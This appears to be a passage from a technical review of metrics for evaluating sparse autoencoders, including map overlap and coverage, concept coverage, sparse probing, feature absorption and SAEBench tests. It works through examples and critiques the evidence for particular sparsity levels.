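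The circuit results are of little use for choosing K, because Marks et al. and Arora et al. varied the number of parts in the circuit, not the number of latents the SAE lets fire. A larger K should leave less of a behaviour in the SAE's errors, but it may also spread the behaviour over more latents. Finding out which effect is stronger would require repeating the same circuit search on SAEs that differ only in L0.

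### A test against supervised dictionaries

A score of 0.8 is hard to judge without knowing what a good dictionary could achieve. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) provide a reference point by building a dictionary from concepts already known to matter for one task.

The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier research found which parts of GPT-2 Small do this and showed that they rely on three attributes: the name that occurs once (Mary), the name that occurs twice (John) and which of the two comes first. Makelov and colleagues give each value of each attribute its own direction. For example, the direction for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the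 average over all sentences. They approximate an activation as the overall average plus three of these directions, one per attribute.

They then compared this dictionary with SAEs in three ways.

**Approximation.** They measured performance by how much the model prefers the right name to the wrong one, which is about 3.3 on average. The *sufficiency* score is the share of this preference that remains when reconstructions replace the activations. For *necessity*, they did the reverse and removed the reconstruction, leaving only the average activation plus the SAE's error:

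necessity = 1 − |m(error only) − m(average)| / |m(original) − m(average)|

If the error contains nothing useful for the task, the model does as badly as it does with the average activation, and the score is 1. For example, if the average activation gave a preference of 0.3 and the error alone gave 0.9, the score would be 1 − 0.6/3, or 0.8.

ReLU SAEs did well on both scores when trained on sentences from the task, but not when trained on general web text. Makelov and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the web text and the task. A score averaged over general text may therefore be weak evidence of whether an SAE can explain a particular behaviour.

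The control test checks whether an edit can change one attribute and leave the others alone, for instance by making the model treat a different name as the answer. With the supervised dictionary, the edit subtracts one direction and adds another. With an SAE, the edit can change two latents in total, usually by removing one and adding one. The edit counts as accurate if the model then predicts the same token as it does with an activation from a sentence that contains the new name.

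High accuracy can be misleading if the edit replaces nearly the whole activation. An SAE with a separate latent for every combination of names and word order could make perfect edits by swapping one latent for another, without separating the attributes. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

ReLU SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary. Gated SAEs, which determine whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, came close to the dictionary, as did Top-K SAEs, which did especially well. This was clearest when the researchers chose the latents that worked best for each edit. The SAEs did less well when the researchers had to choose latents by how well they matched the attribute. SAEs with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values did far worse than trained ones, so the trained directions contain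 information about the task.

Makelov and colleagues checked whether each latent fires on a set of sentences that a person could describe, such as those where the answer is "Mary". They scored each match with F1, which is high only if the latent fires on most of those sentences and on few others. Many latents scored above 0.8, but the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

The Top-K SAEs in the control test used only three active latents, far fewer than is usual for language models. Makelov and colleagues chose three to match the number of attributes, and they trained these SAEs only on sentences that follow the task's templates. The result suggests that a very small K can work when the data vary in a few known ways, but it gives no reason to use such a small K on ordinary text, which varies in far more ways. Extending the test to other tasks takes work, because someone has to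 find the right attributes first.

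## Overlap, union and coverage of activation maps

In an image model, each latent fires at particular positions in the picture, so researchers can see where it is active as well as how strongly. *Map overlap* measures how much the latents' active regions coincide, and *map coverage* is the share of the picture that those regions fill together. Kong and colleagues used both to support their choice of K = 10. They treated low overlap as evidence that latents represent distinct concepts, and high coverage as evidence that the latents together account for how the model generates the picture.

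### How to calculate overlap and coverage

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a fast image generator, using a grid of 16 by 16 positions. They run the encoder separately at every position and collect each latent's 256 values into a map, which is zero wherever the latent is inactive. Stretching this map over the picture gives a heat map. The rest of the calculation is as follows:

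1. Choose the latents to compare and make a heat map for each.
2. Mark the pixels where each latent's value is above a threshold. This gives one region per latent: A₁, A₂ and so on.
3. For each pair of regions, divide the number of pixels in both by the number in at least one. This is the intersection over union: IoU = |A₁ ∩ A₂| / |A₁ ∪ A₂|.
4. Average the IoU over all pairs to get the map overlap.
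5. Count the pixels in at least one region and divide by the number of pixels in the picture to get the map coverage: |A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ A₃ ∪ …| / N.

Suppose a picture has 100 pixels and three latents have regions of 20, 20 and 10 pixels. The first two regions share 5 pixels, and the third touches neither. The first two together cover 20 + 20 − 5 = 35 pixels, so their IoU is 5/35, or 0.143. The other two pairs have an IoU of 0, so averaging over the three pairs gives a map overlap of 0.143/3, or 0.048. All three regions cover 45 pixels, so the map coverage is 45%.

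Both results depend on choices made after training. With a lower threshold, the same three regions might grow to 40, 40 and 20 pixels, with 15 shared by the first two. Overlap would then be 0.077 and coverage 85%. Adding a fourth latent to the original example, with a separate region of 10 pixels, would raise coverage to 55% and halve overlap to 0.024, because there would be six pairs instead of three.

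The overlap score also depends on how IoU is averaged across pictures. Suppose two latents cover 20 pixels between them in one picture and share 10, then cover 80 in another and share none. Averaging the two IoUs gives 0.25, but adding up the pixels from both pictures before dividing gives 10/100, or 0.10.

The choice of latents matters most for coverage. A Top-K SAE has active latents at nearly every position, so if every latent and any positive value counted, coverage would be close to 100% even at K = 1. A lower figure therefore means that the chosen latents are inactive or below the threshold in part of the picture, not that the SAE has no active latents there.

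### IoU in Network Dissection

The use of IoU to interpret units inside a network goes back to Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. They compared each unit's region with regions people had labelled, such as "cat" or "leg", so they looked for a *high* IoU.

Network Dissection set a threshold for each unit so that the unit's activation exceeded the threshold at 0.5% of all positions in the data set. To compare a unit with a concept, it added up the intersections between the unit's above-threshold regions and the concept's labelled regions over many pictures, then divided by the sum of the unions. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if this ratio was above 0.04. For a whole layer, it counted how many different concepts had a detector, an early form of concept coverage.

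One of their experiments suggests that this count does measure disentanglement. They applied a random rotation to the activations of a 256-unit layer in AlexNet, an image classifier. This loses no information, as with the two features turned by 45 degrees, yet the rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts. Most of the concepts that had lined up with individual units no longer did.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the cut-off of 0.04 as surprisingly low and points out that even the best examples in the original paper had an IoU of only about 0.3. Scores are low partly because a unit's region can be much smaller than the concept's. If the unit's region contains 0.5% of all positions and the concept fills 5%, their IoU can't exceed about 0.1, even if the unit never fires outside the concept. Bau and colleagues found that changing the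 cut-off changed the number of detectors but not which networks had more of them. The critique's other objection, that a match between regions doesn't show that the network uses the unit to represent the concept, is harder to answer.

Kong and colleagues use IoU without labels, to compare latents with each other. A low IoU between two latents shows only that they fire in different places, not what either represents. Labels allow IoU to be used to identify concepts, since a high IoU with a labelled region is evidence that a unit detects the labelled concept.

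### The experiment with K = 4, 10 and 100

Stable Diffusion 1.4, the image generator in this experiment, starts with random noise and removes it in steps. Timesteps count down, so the model forms the overall layout at high timesteps and adds detail at low ones. Kong and colleagues trained SAEs with 5,120 latents and K = 10 at timesteps 899, 500 and 100. To test the effect of sparsity, they trained two more at timestep 500, with K = 4 and K = 100. They generated 100 pictures of pandas from different random seeds and measured the overlap and coverage of the latents' heat maps at timestep 500.

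| K | Map overlap (mean IoU) | Map coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.108 ± 0.128 | 26.37% ± 17.24 |
| 10 | 0.089 ± 0.079 | 47.90% ± 12.50 |
| 100 | 0.235 ± 0.132 | 37.46% ± 17.31 |

K = 10 has the lowest overlap and the highest coverage. Kong and colleagues conclude that weak sparsity makes the maps overlap, while strong sparsity leaves so much of the image uncovered that the latents can't explain how the model generates it.

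They also compared the concept graphs for each K. To build a graph, they listed the latents with the highest average activation in each of 10,000 pictures and ran PC on the lists, using every latent that appeared on at least one. For the comparison, they replaced only the SAE at timestep 500 and kept K = 10 at the other two timesteps.

At K = 10, the graphs resemble a breakdown of the subject into parts. In a panda graph, one latent at timestep 899 covers the whole animal, two at timestep 500 cover different parts of it, and three at timestep 100 capture finer details. At K = 100, many edges are redundant or connect unrelated concepts. At K = 4, the graph is too thin, as in the cat example.

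This comparison is visual, and the length of the lists could account for part of the difference. If the lists get longer as K rises, more latents enter the graph. Kong and colleagues counted about 280 distinct concepts across 1,000 pictures when K was 1 and about 1,400 when it was 10. Five times as many latents at the middle timestep would allow five times as many edges to each of the other timesteps, so the graph could become denser even if the latents were just as good. Using lists of the same length for every SAE would remove this problem.

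### Does the table support K = 10?

The ± figures are probably standard deviations across pictures, though Kong and colleagues don't say. If 0.128 were a standard error over 100 pictures, the standard deviation would be ten times as large, or 1.28, but a quantity between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.5. If the figures are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between two SAEs is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations, divided by 10.

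| Comparison | Difference in overlap | Standard error | Difference in coverage (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 10 minus K = 4 | −0.019 | 0.015 | +21.5 | 2.1 |
| K = 10 minus K = 100 | −0.146 | 0.015 | +10.4 | 2.1 |
| K = 4 minus K = 100 | −0.127 | 0.018 | −11.1 | 2.4 |

The difference in overlap between K = 4 and K = 10 is 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. All the other differences are more than four standard errors. The table supports K = 10 over K = 4 on coverage alone, and over K = 100 on both measures. If the three SAEs processed the same 100 pictures, comparing them picture by picture would measure the differences more precisely.

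At K = 4, the standard deviation of the overlap (IoU) is larger than its mean. IoU can't be negative, so this suggests that the maps hardly overlap in most pictures and overlap heavily in a few. The median overlap would be informative.

These standard errors measure variation between pictures of pandas, not between training runs. Each K had only one SAE. Nelson and colleagues found that two Top-K SAEs trained on the same language-model activations can differ in most of their active latents, so another SAE with K = 10 might have quite different coverage. The three values of K are also far apart, so the best value could be an untested one, such as 7 or 40.

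Kong and colleagues also don't give the threshold, the number of maps per picture or how they averaged pairs for this experiment. They state a threshold of 0.1 for a separate measurement of map size, but not whether they used it here. The number of maps matters more because it may vary with K. They describe the maps as those of "intermediate" nodes, which suggests that they took latents from the concept graphs. If the K = 4 graph has fewer nodes at timestep 500, it supplies fewer maps, and that alone would lower its coverage.

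The fall in coverage from K = 10 to K = 100 is harder to explain. If strong sparsity causes low coverage, the SAE with K = 100 should have the highest coverage, since its sparsity is the weakest, but its coverage is 10 points lower than at K = 10. One possible reason is that the SAE divides the activation among 100 latents at each position, so each takes a smaller value and fewer pixels pass a fixed threshold. Another is that nearly all the chosen latents respond to the panda and not the background. Publishing the size of each map would help decide between these explanations.

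Other work on image SAEs doesn't settle which K is best, because it uses different measures. Surkov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 5,120 latents and found that variance explained rose with every increase in K. They used K = 160 for their main experiments, 16 times the value Kong and colleagues prefer, though for a different image generator. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares values of K by variance explained, L0 and a score for how consistently a latent responds to one kind of picture. Repeating the overlap and coverage measurements on these SAEs would show whether the peak at K = 10 is specific to one model and one animal.

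### How much overlap to expect by chance

Large maps overlap more than small ones even if their positions are unrelated. Suppose two latents each cover a share p of the picture, at random. The share covered by both is p², and the share covered by at least one is 2p − p². The expected IoU is therefore about

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

| Share of the picture covered by each map | IoU expected by chance |
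|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.33 |

An overlap of 0.1 is higher than chance for maps that cover 5% of the picture and lower than chance for maps that cover 30%. Kong and colleagues measured map size separately and found that, at timestep 500, the strongest latent covered 30% of the picture on average, while the ten strongest covered an average of 17% each. Maps of these sizes would have IoUs of 0.18 and 0.09 by chance. The reported overlap of 0.089 for K = 10 could therefore mean that the latents tend to activate in different places or that their positions are unrelated, depending on how many maps were included in the calculation.

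Coverage provides a rough check. For each reported overlap, the table below gives the size that randomly placed maps would need to produce it, calculated by inverting the formula. It then compares the area of the union of two such maps with the coverage that Kong and colleagues report for all their maps.

| K | Reported overlap | Size of random maps with this overlap | Area covered by two of them | Reported coverage |
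|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.108 | 19% | 35% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.089 | 16% | 30% | 48% |
| 100 | 0.235 | 38% | 62% | 37% |

At K = 100, two randomly placed maps with the reported overlap would cover far more of the picture than all the real maps do. The real maps must therefore each cover less than 38% of the picture and be concentrated in the same part of it. The same seems to be true at K = 4, though less clearly. At K = 10, about four randomly placed maps would produce both the reported overlap and the reported coverage, so there is no sign of overlap beyond chance. This supports K = 10 somewhat more strongly than the raw overlap does. But the calculation is only approximate, because it applies a formula for one pair of equal-sized maps to averages over very different pictures.

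Real maps also aren't scattered evenly. *SAeUron* (2025), which uses BatchTopK SAEs on an image generator, reports that central, detailed parts of a picture have more active latents than the background, so two unrelated latents will tend to overlap near the centre. A better baseline would compare one latent's map with another latent's map from a different picture. This keeps the maps' sizes, shapes and concentration near the centre, but removes any link due to a particular picture's content.

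The same finding makes coverage harder to interpret. A plain background contains little information, so an SAE that can vary the number of active latents uses fewer of them there. Its coverage may then be lower than a Top-K SAE's because it distributes latents more efficiently. If a panda fills 40% of a picture and someone chooses only latents that describe the panda, the ideal coverage is 40%, and a higher figure would mean that some latents fire outside the panda.

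### When overlap is correct

Latents for a whole and its part *should* overlap. If a "face" latent covers 20% of a picture and an "eye" latent covers 1%, all of it within the face, their IoU is 1/20, or 0.05. If a third latent covers the central part of the face, 12% of the picture, its IoU with the face latent is 0.6, so the larger part adds much more to the average overlap. Dividing the intersection by the area of the smaller region instead gives 1 in both cases, which identifies the regions as nested. Kong and colleagues' method separates some wholes and parts by putting them at different timesteps, but a single timestep can still contain both.

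Different concepts can also occupy the same pixels. In the labelled data set behind *Network Dissection*, a black pixel on a cat's leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black", so three perfect latents for those concepts would all fire there. On a picture of a black cat, the maps for "cat" and "black" would be nearly identical, although one represents an animal and the other a colour.

As with the knight and the horse, a test of overlap can tell such concepts apart only if some pictures show them separately. If one latent fires on white cats and the other on black cars, they represent different things, however much they overlap on black cats. A hundred pictures of pandas can't be used to tell black fur from ears, because panda ears are always black.

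### When low overlap is misleading

Latents that represent nothing useful can get perfect overlap and coverage scores. If each of 16 latents fired in a different square of a four-by-four grid regardless of what the picture contained, they would detect only position. Yet their overlap would be 0 and their coverage 100%, better than any SAE in Kong and colleagues' table.

Some real latents come close to this. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) examines eight latents, chosen by a fixed rule, from a group it labels "late". Six of them had most of their activation at the border of the picture. Only one of the eight had an object in common across the pictures that activated it most strongly. These eight may not be typical, since the dictionary as a whole was no more concentrated on the border than a comparison design's dictionary. Including such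 latents in a coverage calculation would raise the score without making the picture any easier to explain.

Mixing concepts in one latent can also leave the overlap unchanged. A latent that represents both eyes and wheels may fire in only a small region of each picture, on the eyes in a portrait and on the wheels in a street scene, so its overlap with other latents would be low in both. The heat map shows where a latent fires, not its decoder direction, and two latents with similar directions can fire in separate places.

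Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, describes a latent in a classifier of aircraft types. It fires mainly on the rear landing gear and sometimes near the engine, but only in pictures of the Boeing 737. A map over the wheels can't show by itself whether the latent represents landing gear, this aircraft or a combination of the two.

### Testing whether a latent causes what it covers

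A latent can be active in a region without affecting what the model draws there. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, dealt with this problem in an older kind of image generator. They first used IoU to find units whose regions matched objects such as trees. They then forced sets of units to zero in one version of a picture (ablation) and to a high value in another (insertion). The average causal effect is the difference in how often the object appears:

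effect = (share of positions with trees after insertion) − (share after ablation)

If trees fill 30% of the positions after insertion and 5% after ablation, the effect is 0.25. For comparisons between objects, the researchers also divide by how common each object is. A high IoU didn't guarantee an effect, so they searched separately for the sets of units with the largest effects. Objects tended to depend on several units at once.

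For an SAE, the equivalent test could work as follows:

1. Generate a picture from a fixed prompt and random seed, and record the region where a latent is active.
2. Generate it again from the same prompt and seed, but subtract the latent's contribution from the activations in that region.
3. Measure how much each pixel changes and what share of the change falls inside the latent's region.
4. Repeat with other latents and add up the areas that change, which gives a coverage figure based on effects.

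Surkov and colleagues describe a suitable method for step 2. They add or subtract a latent's decoder direction at chosen positions and leave the rest of the activation alone. This preserves whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, so a poor reconstruction can't cause the change.

The test needs controls because almost any interference with an image generator changes the picture. In the aircraft study, Sharma suppresses the chosen latent either at its strongest position or at all 49 grid positions and, as a control, does the same with a random latent. He also compares blurring the part of the picture where the latent is most active with blurring a random part. Since his method replaces activations with SAE reconstructions, he also runs the reconstruction without suppressing any latent, to isolate the effect of reconstruction error. For an image generator, the random latent should also match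 the chosen one in strength and area, since removing a strong, widespread latent will usually change the picture more.

Removing latents one at a time can underestimate their importance. If two latents duplicate each other, the model may draw the same panda when either is missing and fail only when both are. This is a particular risk at K = 100, where the maps overlap most, so a comparison between values of K should include removing latents in groups.

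Kong and colleagues ran a simpler version of the test on their main SAEs. They generated pictures from 10,000 prompts and deactivated the strongest latent at each timestep. They measured the change with LPIPS, a score of how different two pictures look, where 0 means no difference. The table compares these scores with the average area the strongest latent covered, which they measured separately on 1,000 samples.

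| Timestep | Area covered by the strongest latent | Change after deactivating it (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 899 | 53% | 0.220 |
| 500 | 30% | 0.020 |
| 100 | 27% | 0.002 |

The strongest latents at timesteps 500 and 100 cover almost the same area, but deactivating the one at timestep 500 changes the picture ten times as much. Area is therefore a poor predictor of a latent's effect, at least when comparing timesteps. Part of the difference is probably because a change at timestep 100 has few steps left to spread. Even at timestep 500, where the overlap and coverage figures come from, the change is small for a latent that covers nearly a third of the picture.

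LPIPS compares whole pictures, so these results don't show whether the changes fall inside the latents' regions. Recording where the changes occur, and repeating the test with K = 4 and K = 100, would show whether the higher coverage at K = 10 means the latents there control more of the picture.

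## Coverage of known concepts and tests of disentanglement

Map coverage measures how much of a picture the active latents fill, but not which concepts they detect. *Concept coverage* starts from a list of labelled concepts and measures how many of them an SAE has a latent for. Researchers score every latent on how well it detects each concept and keep each concept's best score. They then count the concepts whose best score passes a threshold or average the best scores.

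### Coverage in board games

Board games come with a complete list of concepts and reliable labels because their rules define each position exactly, whereas ordinary text rarely has both. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on a small language model that had learned chess from the move lists of 16 million games. The model's training data included no pictures or diagrams of the board, but a linear probe can read the position of the pieces from its activations. The researchers listed 768 properties such as "there is a white knight on f3", one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, as well as strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned.

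They count a latent as on when its value exceeds some fraction of its maximum, and try fractions from 0 to 0.9. For each property they take the latent with the highest F1, which combines precision (the share of the latent's firings where the property is present) with recall (the share of cases with the property where the latent fires). Coverage is the average of these best scores. Suppose a knight is on f3 in 100 positions. A latent that fires on 60 of them and on 20 other positions has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.67.

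This measure is low when several latents split a concept between them. Suppose ten latents each fire on a different tenth of those 100 positions and nowhere else. Each has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.1, so the best F1 is 0.18, even though the ten together detect the knight every time.

A second measure, *board reconstruction*, handles this case. The researchers use 1,000 games to find every latent with a precision of at least 0.95 for some property. On 1,000 other games, they predict that a property is present whenever any of its high-precision latents is on, and compare the predicted board with the real one. The ten narrow latents would get a full score for the knight, while the single latent with a precision of 0.75 would not count. An SAE with low coverage but good board reconstruction has probably split its concepts across several latents.

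Both measures depend on what the researchers thought to list. A latent that tracks something real but unlisted adds nothing to either score.

### The Earth-embedding result

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) applied concept coverage to AlphaEarth, a model that summarizes a year of satellite imagery as 64 numbers for each 10-metre square of land. The labels came from existing maps of features such as land cover, soil and roads, and 159 classes were common enough to test. The SAEs had 1,024 latents, with about 16 active per square.

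They scored each latent by its AUROC, the probability that its value is higher on a random square of the class than on a random square outside it, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. They subtracted scores below 0.5 from 1, so a latent that turns off over water counts as detecting water. Their *unique coverage* is the number of classes for which at least one latent reaches a given AUROC.

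| Representation | Classes covered at 0.60 | Classes covered at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Original 64 numbers | 151 | 147 |
| Principal components | 153 | 143 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 146 | 126 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 140 | 116 |
| ReLU SAE with L1 penalty | 111 | 87 |
| BatchTopK SAE with a frozen random decoder | 129 | 110 |
| Untrained random dictionary | 120 | 88 |

High coverage doesn't show that a representation is disentangled. The original embedding and its principal components, which are the same 64 dimensions rotated to line up with the directions of greatest variance, both cover more classes than any SAE, but neither is disentangled. When Benson and colleagues sorted the classes into 20 groups, such as water, forest and cropland, the median dimension of the original embedding reached 0.65 for 12 groups. A dimension that is weakly related to almost everything helps to cover many classes without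 representing any one of them.

The scoring rule also works against sparse latents. If a latent fires on a share q of a class and nowhere else, it wins the comparison whenever it fires and ties otherwise, so

AUROC = q + (1 − q)/2 = 0.5 + q/2

A latent that fires only on one class has to fire on 20% of that class to reach an AUROC of 0.60, and on 30% to reach 0.65. With 16 of 1,024 latents active, the average latent fires on only 1.6% of all squares. A latent that fired on 15% of the world's forest and nowhere else would have perfect precision, but its AUROC would be 0.575, so it would not cover "forest". This probably explains why the BatchTopK SAE loses 24 classes when the threshold is raised, while the original embedding loses only 4.

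For the same reason, a larger K can improve the result without producing better latents. The researchers also tested OlmoEarth, a satellite model with 768-dimensional embeddings, using SAEs with 4,096 latents. At K = 16, at least 98% of latents matched no concept group. At K = 192, about 600 latents matched at least one, but about 1,000 did when the decoder was random and stayed fixed during training. The increase must therefore come largely from latents firing more often.

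Benson and colleagues credit unique coverage to *SAEBench*, but none of the eight tests in *SAEBench* counts covered classes in this way. The closest precedent is the board-game measure, which averages F1 scores instead of counting classes above an AUROC threshold. When a concept is rare, a latent that also fires on many other inputs gets a low F1 score, but it can reach an AUROC of 0.60 with only a slight tendency to activate more strongly on the concept.

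Comparisons also need to apply the same rule to every representation. If each unit were credited only with its best class, the original embedding could cover at most 64 classes, and the SAEs would appear far better.

### Adding a measure of specificity

Coverage should be paired with a measure of how many concepts each latent responds to. Benson and colleagues counted the concept groups that each latent matched, excluding latents that did no better than chance on any class. In the Matryoshka SAE, 80% of the remaining latents matched no group and 8% matched exactly one. The combined 88% that matched at most one group is not strong evidence of disentanglement, because a latent that matches no listed group could represent an unlisted concept or nothing in particular.

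The SAE with the frozen random decoder did just as well, at 89%. Its directions are arbitrary, so this kind of specificity comes from sparsity alone. A latent that rarely fires can't reach the threshold for many groups. A combined score, which gives each matching latent one point divided by the number of groups it matches and adds up the points, didn't solve the problem either. The SAE with the frozen decoder scored 167, compared with 149 for the trained BatchTopK SAE. Even an untrained dictionary's score rose from 16 to 133 when it grew from 64 to 1,024 latents.

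*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) measures specificity by starting with labelled concepts. It lists the units with the highest average activation for each concept, then computes the intersection over union of all the lists. On DBpedia, a set of texts in 14 categories, nearly 9% of a language model's most active neurons were on all 14 lists. The paper concludes that larger SAEs are better able to give concepts their own latents. However, a latent that responds to 13 of the 14 categories would not be in the intersection, so the score can be low even when many concepts share latents. Averaging the overlap over pairs of concepts would detect this sharing.

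In the Earth study, training improved reconstruction much more than coverage. The trained BatchTopK SAE left 2.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 22% with the frozen decoder, but it covered 140 classes compared with 129. Each figure comes from a single training run. A researcher who wants to use coverage or specificity as evidence for a value of K should therefore compute the same scores for a frozen decoder with the same K and number of latents, because only the margin over that baseline reflects what the dictionary has learned.

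### Sparse probing

A probe can get high accuracy from an SAE even if no latent represents the concept, because it can add up weak evidence from thousands of latents. Sparse probing prevents this by limiting the probe to a few latents. A probe limited to one latent will be accurate if the concept has its own latent, but not if the evidence is spread thinly across 50.

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues run the test as follows:

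1. Take texts that have a concept and texts that don't, and average each latent's value over the tokens of each text.
2. Choose the latent whose average differs most between the two groups.
3. Train a logistic regression on that latent's values.
4. Measure its accuracy on new texts.

They use 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing a person's profession from a biography, the language of a document or the topic of a news story. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts.

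SAE latents did much better than single entries of the model's activation, which reached an average accuracy of 0.65 on Gemma 2 2B. But different SAEs scored within a narrow range, so the test gives little evidence about which design, width or L0 is best. A moderate L0 sometimes did best, but the highest scores with one latent came from ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200. Gao and colleagues had already called their own version of the test noisy.

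The test also can't show that a latent detects *only* the concept in question. Suppose most nurses in a set of biographies are women and most of the other people are men. A latent for "female" would then predict "nurse" fairly well, and the probe's accuracy would count in the SAE's favour.

### Feature absorption

A latent can also fail to activate on some examples of its own concept when another concept implies it, as "snake" implies "starts with S". Suppose one latent points along the direction for "starts with S" and another along the direction for "snake". Both have to activate on the token "snake". If the snake latent's decoder direction also includes the "starts with S" direction, it can reconstruct the token equally well without the "starts with S" latent, which leaves one fewer latent active.

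*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes this problem, called feature absorption, as a failure to learn a hierarchy. The latent for the general concept doesn't fire on part of the specific one, because firing both latents would increase the sparsity penalty. For example, a "starts with S" latent might fire on 95% of words that begin with S and miss an arbitrary 5%. Someone who looked only at the examples where it fires would see a clear pattern and might never notice the exceptions.

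First letters make a good test because the labels are free and certain. *SAEBench* adapts the measure from *A Is for Absorption*:

1. For each letter, train a probe on the model's own activations. Its direction, p, serves as the true direction of the feature.
2. Find the latent that best predicts the letter. Add the next-best latents as long as each raises the F1 by more than 0.03. These are the letter's main latents. Allowing several means that an SAE with separate latents for "s" and "S", for example, isn't penalized.
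3. For each test token that the probe classifies correctly, compute how much each active latent contributes along p (its value times the dot product of its decoder direction with p).
4. If the main latents contribute less than the full amount in the model's activation, add up the positive contributions of all other latents.

The score for a token is

absorption = (contribution of other latents) / (contribution of other latents + contribution of main latents)

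If the main latents contribute 2 along p on "snake" and other latents contribute 6, absorption is 6/8, or 0.75. If the main latents contribute the full amount, absorption is 0. The SAE's score is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

The original measure also required that deleting the absorbing latent change the model's answer to a spelling question. Karvonen and colleagues dropped this condition because it fails in later layers, once the model has moved the information to another token. They also count partial absorption, where the main latent still fires but weakly.

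Absorption falls as L0 rises, which fits the explanation, since an SAE with many active latents gains little by keeping one silent. The formula probably doesn't cause this fall. With the settings in *SAEBench*, any latent with a positive contribution along p counts as absorbing, including unrelated latents that overlap slightly with p by chance. More active latents should mean more of these accidental contributions, which would raise the score. Absorption also gets worse as dictionaries grow from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, except in Matryoshka SAEs, where it hardly changes. A larger dictionary has more room for specific latents that can take over part of a general one.

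The test covers only one kind of hierarchy, so it is unclear how well the scores apply to pairs such as "pig" and "mammal".

### Removing or swapping a concept

Probing and absorption scores describe when latents fire and where they point. *SAEBench* also includes tests that change the latents and check whether one concept changes while others stay the same.

*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong lesson. For one version, the researchers train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier learns to rely on gender as well as profession. They then find the latents most relevant to gender, set them to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set that includes male nurses and female professors. The score is

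SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

where the best possible accuracy is that of a classifier trained directly on profession. If the accuracy is 0.65 before removal and 0.80 after, and the best possible is 0.95, the score is 0.5. The main results use 20 latents. An SAE that spreads gender over 200 latents would score badly, because most of the information would survive. An SAE that mixes gender with profession would also score badly, since removing the mixed latents would destroy the information that the classifier should use.

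*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) extends this to several classes and doesn't need correlated labels. The researchers train one probe for each of five professions, or five product categories. They set to zero the latents most relevant to one class, then measure how much accuracy each probe loses:

TPP = (average loss for the targeted class) − (average loss for the other classes)

If removing the "dentist" latents lowers the accuracy of the dentist probe by 20 percentage points and that of the other probes by 3, the score is 0.17. (The formula as printed in *SAEBench* has the opposite sign, which would make good separation negative, but the text treats high scores as good.)

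RAVEL, which other researchers created to evaluate interpretability methods in general, uses facts about cities and Nobel laureates. For example, the aim might be to make the model place Paris in Japan while still associating it with French. The procedure encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, copies the values of selected latents from Tokyo to Paris, and puts the decoded result back into the model. A mask trained on 7,000 examples selects which latents to copy. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. A supervised method that learns its own directions for the task scored 0.87, which gives an idea of what a good dictionary could achieve.

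The number of latents a test changes affects what it measures. SCR and TPP require a concept to fit into a small, fixed number of latents, while the RAVEL mask can select any number. An SAE could therefore do well on RAVEL even with a concept spread over hundreds of latents, as long as those latents encode nothing else.

### The tests favour different L0 values

The table shows which L0 values tended to do best on each test for the 65,000-latent SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B.

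| Test | What a high score requires | L0 that tends to do best |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | A short description predicts when a latent fires | Low |
| Sparse probing | One latent predicts a concept | Moderate, with little difference overall |
| SCR | Removing 20 latents removes an unwanted concept | Moderate |
| Absorption | General latents fire on all their cases | High |
| TPP | Removing 20 latents affects only one class | Above 400 |
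| RAVEL | Copying latents changes only one attribute | Above 400 |

The most surprising disagreement is that TPP scores favor a high L0 and SCR scores don't, even though the two metrics are closely related and remove the same number of latents. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a low L0 forces several concepts into each active latent, which harms disentanglement. This matches the proofs and synthetic experiments on mixing, and it would explain the TPP and RAVEL results. But it should lower SCR scores too, and Karvonen and colleagues have no explanation for the SCR results.

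Reconstruction error could also play a part. SCR and TPP add the SAE's error back after removing latents, so if an SAE with a low L0 leaves part of a concept in its error, no choice of latents can remove that part. This would favour a high L0, but it too applies equally to both tests. RAVEL leaves the error out, so a poor reconstruction might damage the model's knowledge of Paris before any edit. This may not matter much, though, because adding the error back made RAVEL scores slightly worse, often by about 0.02.

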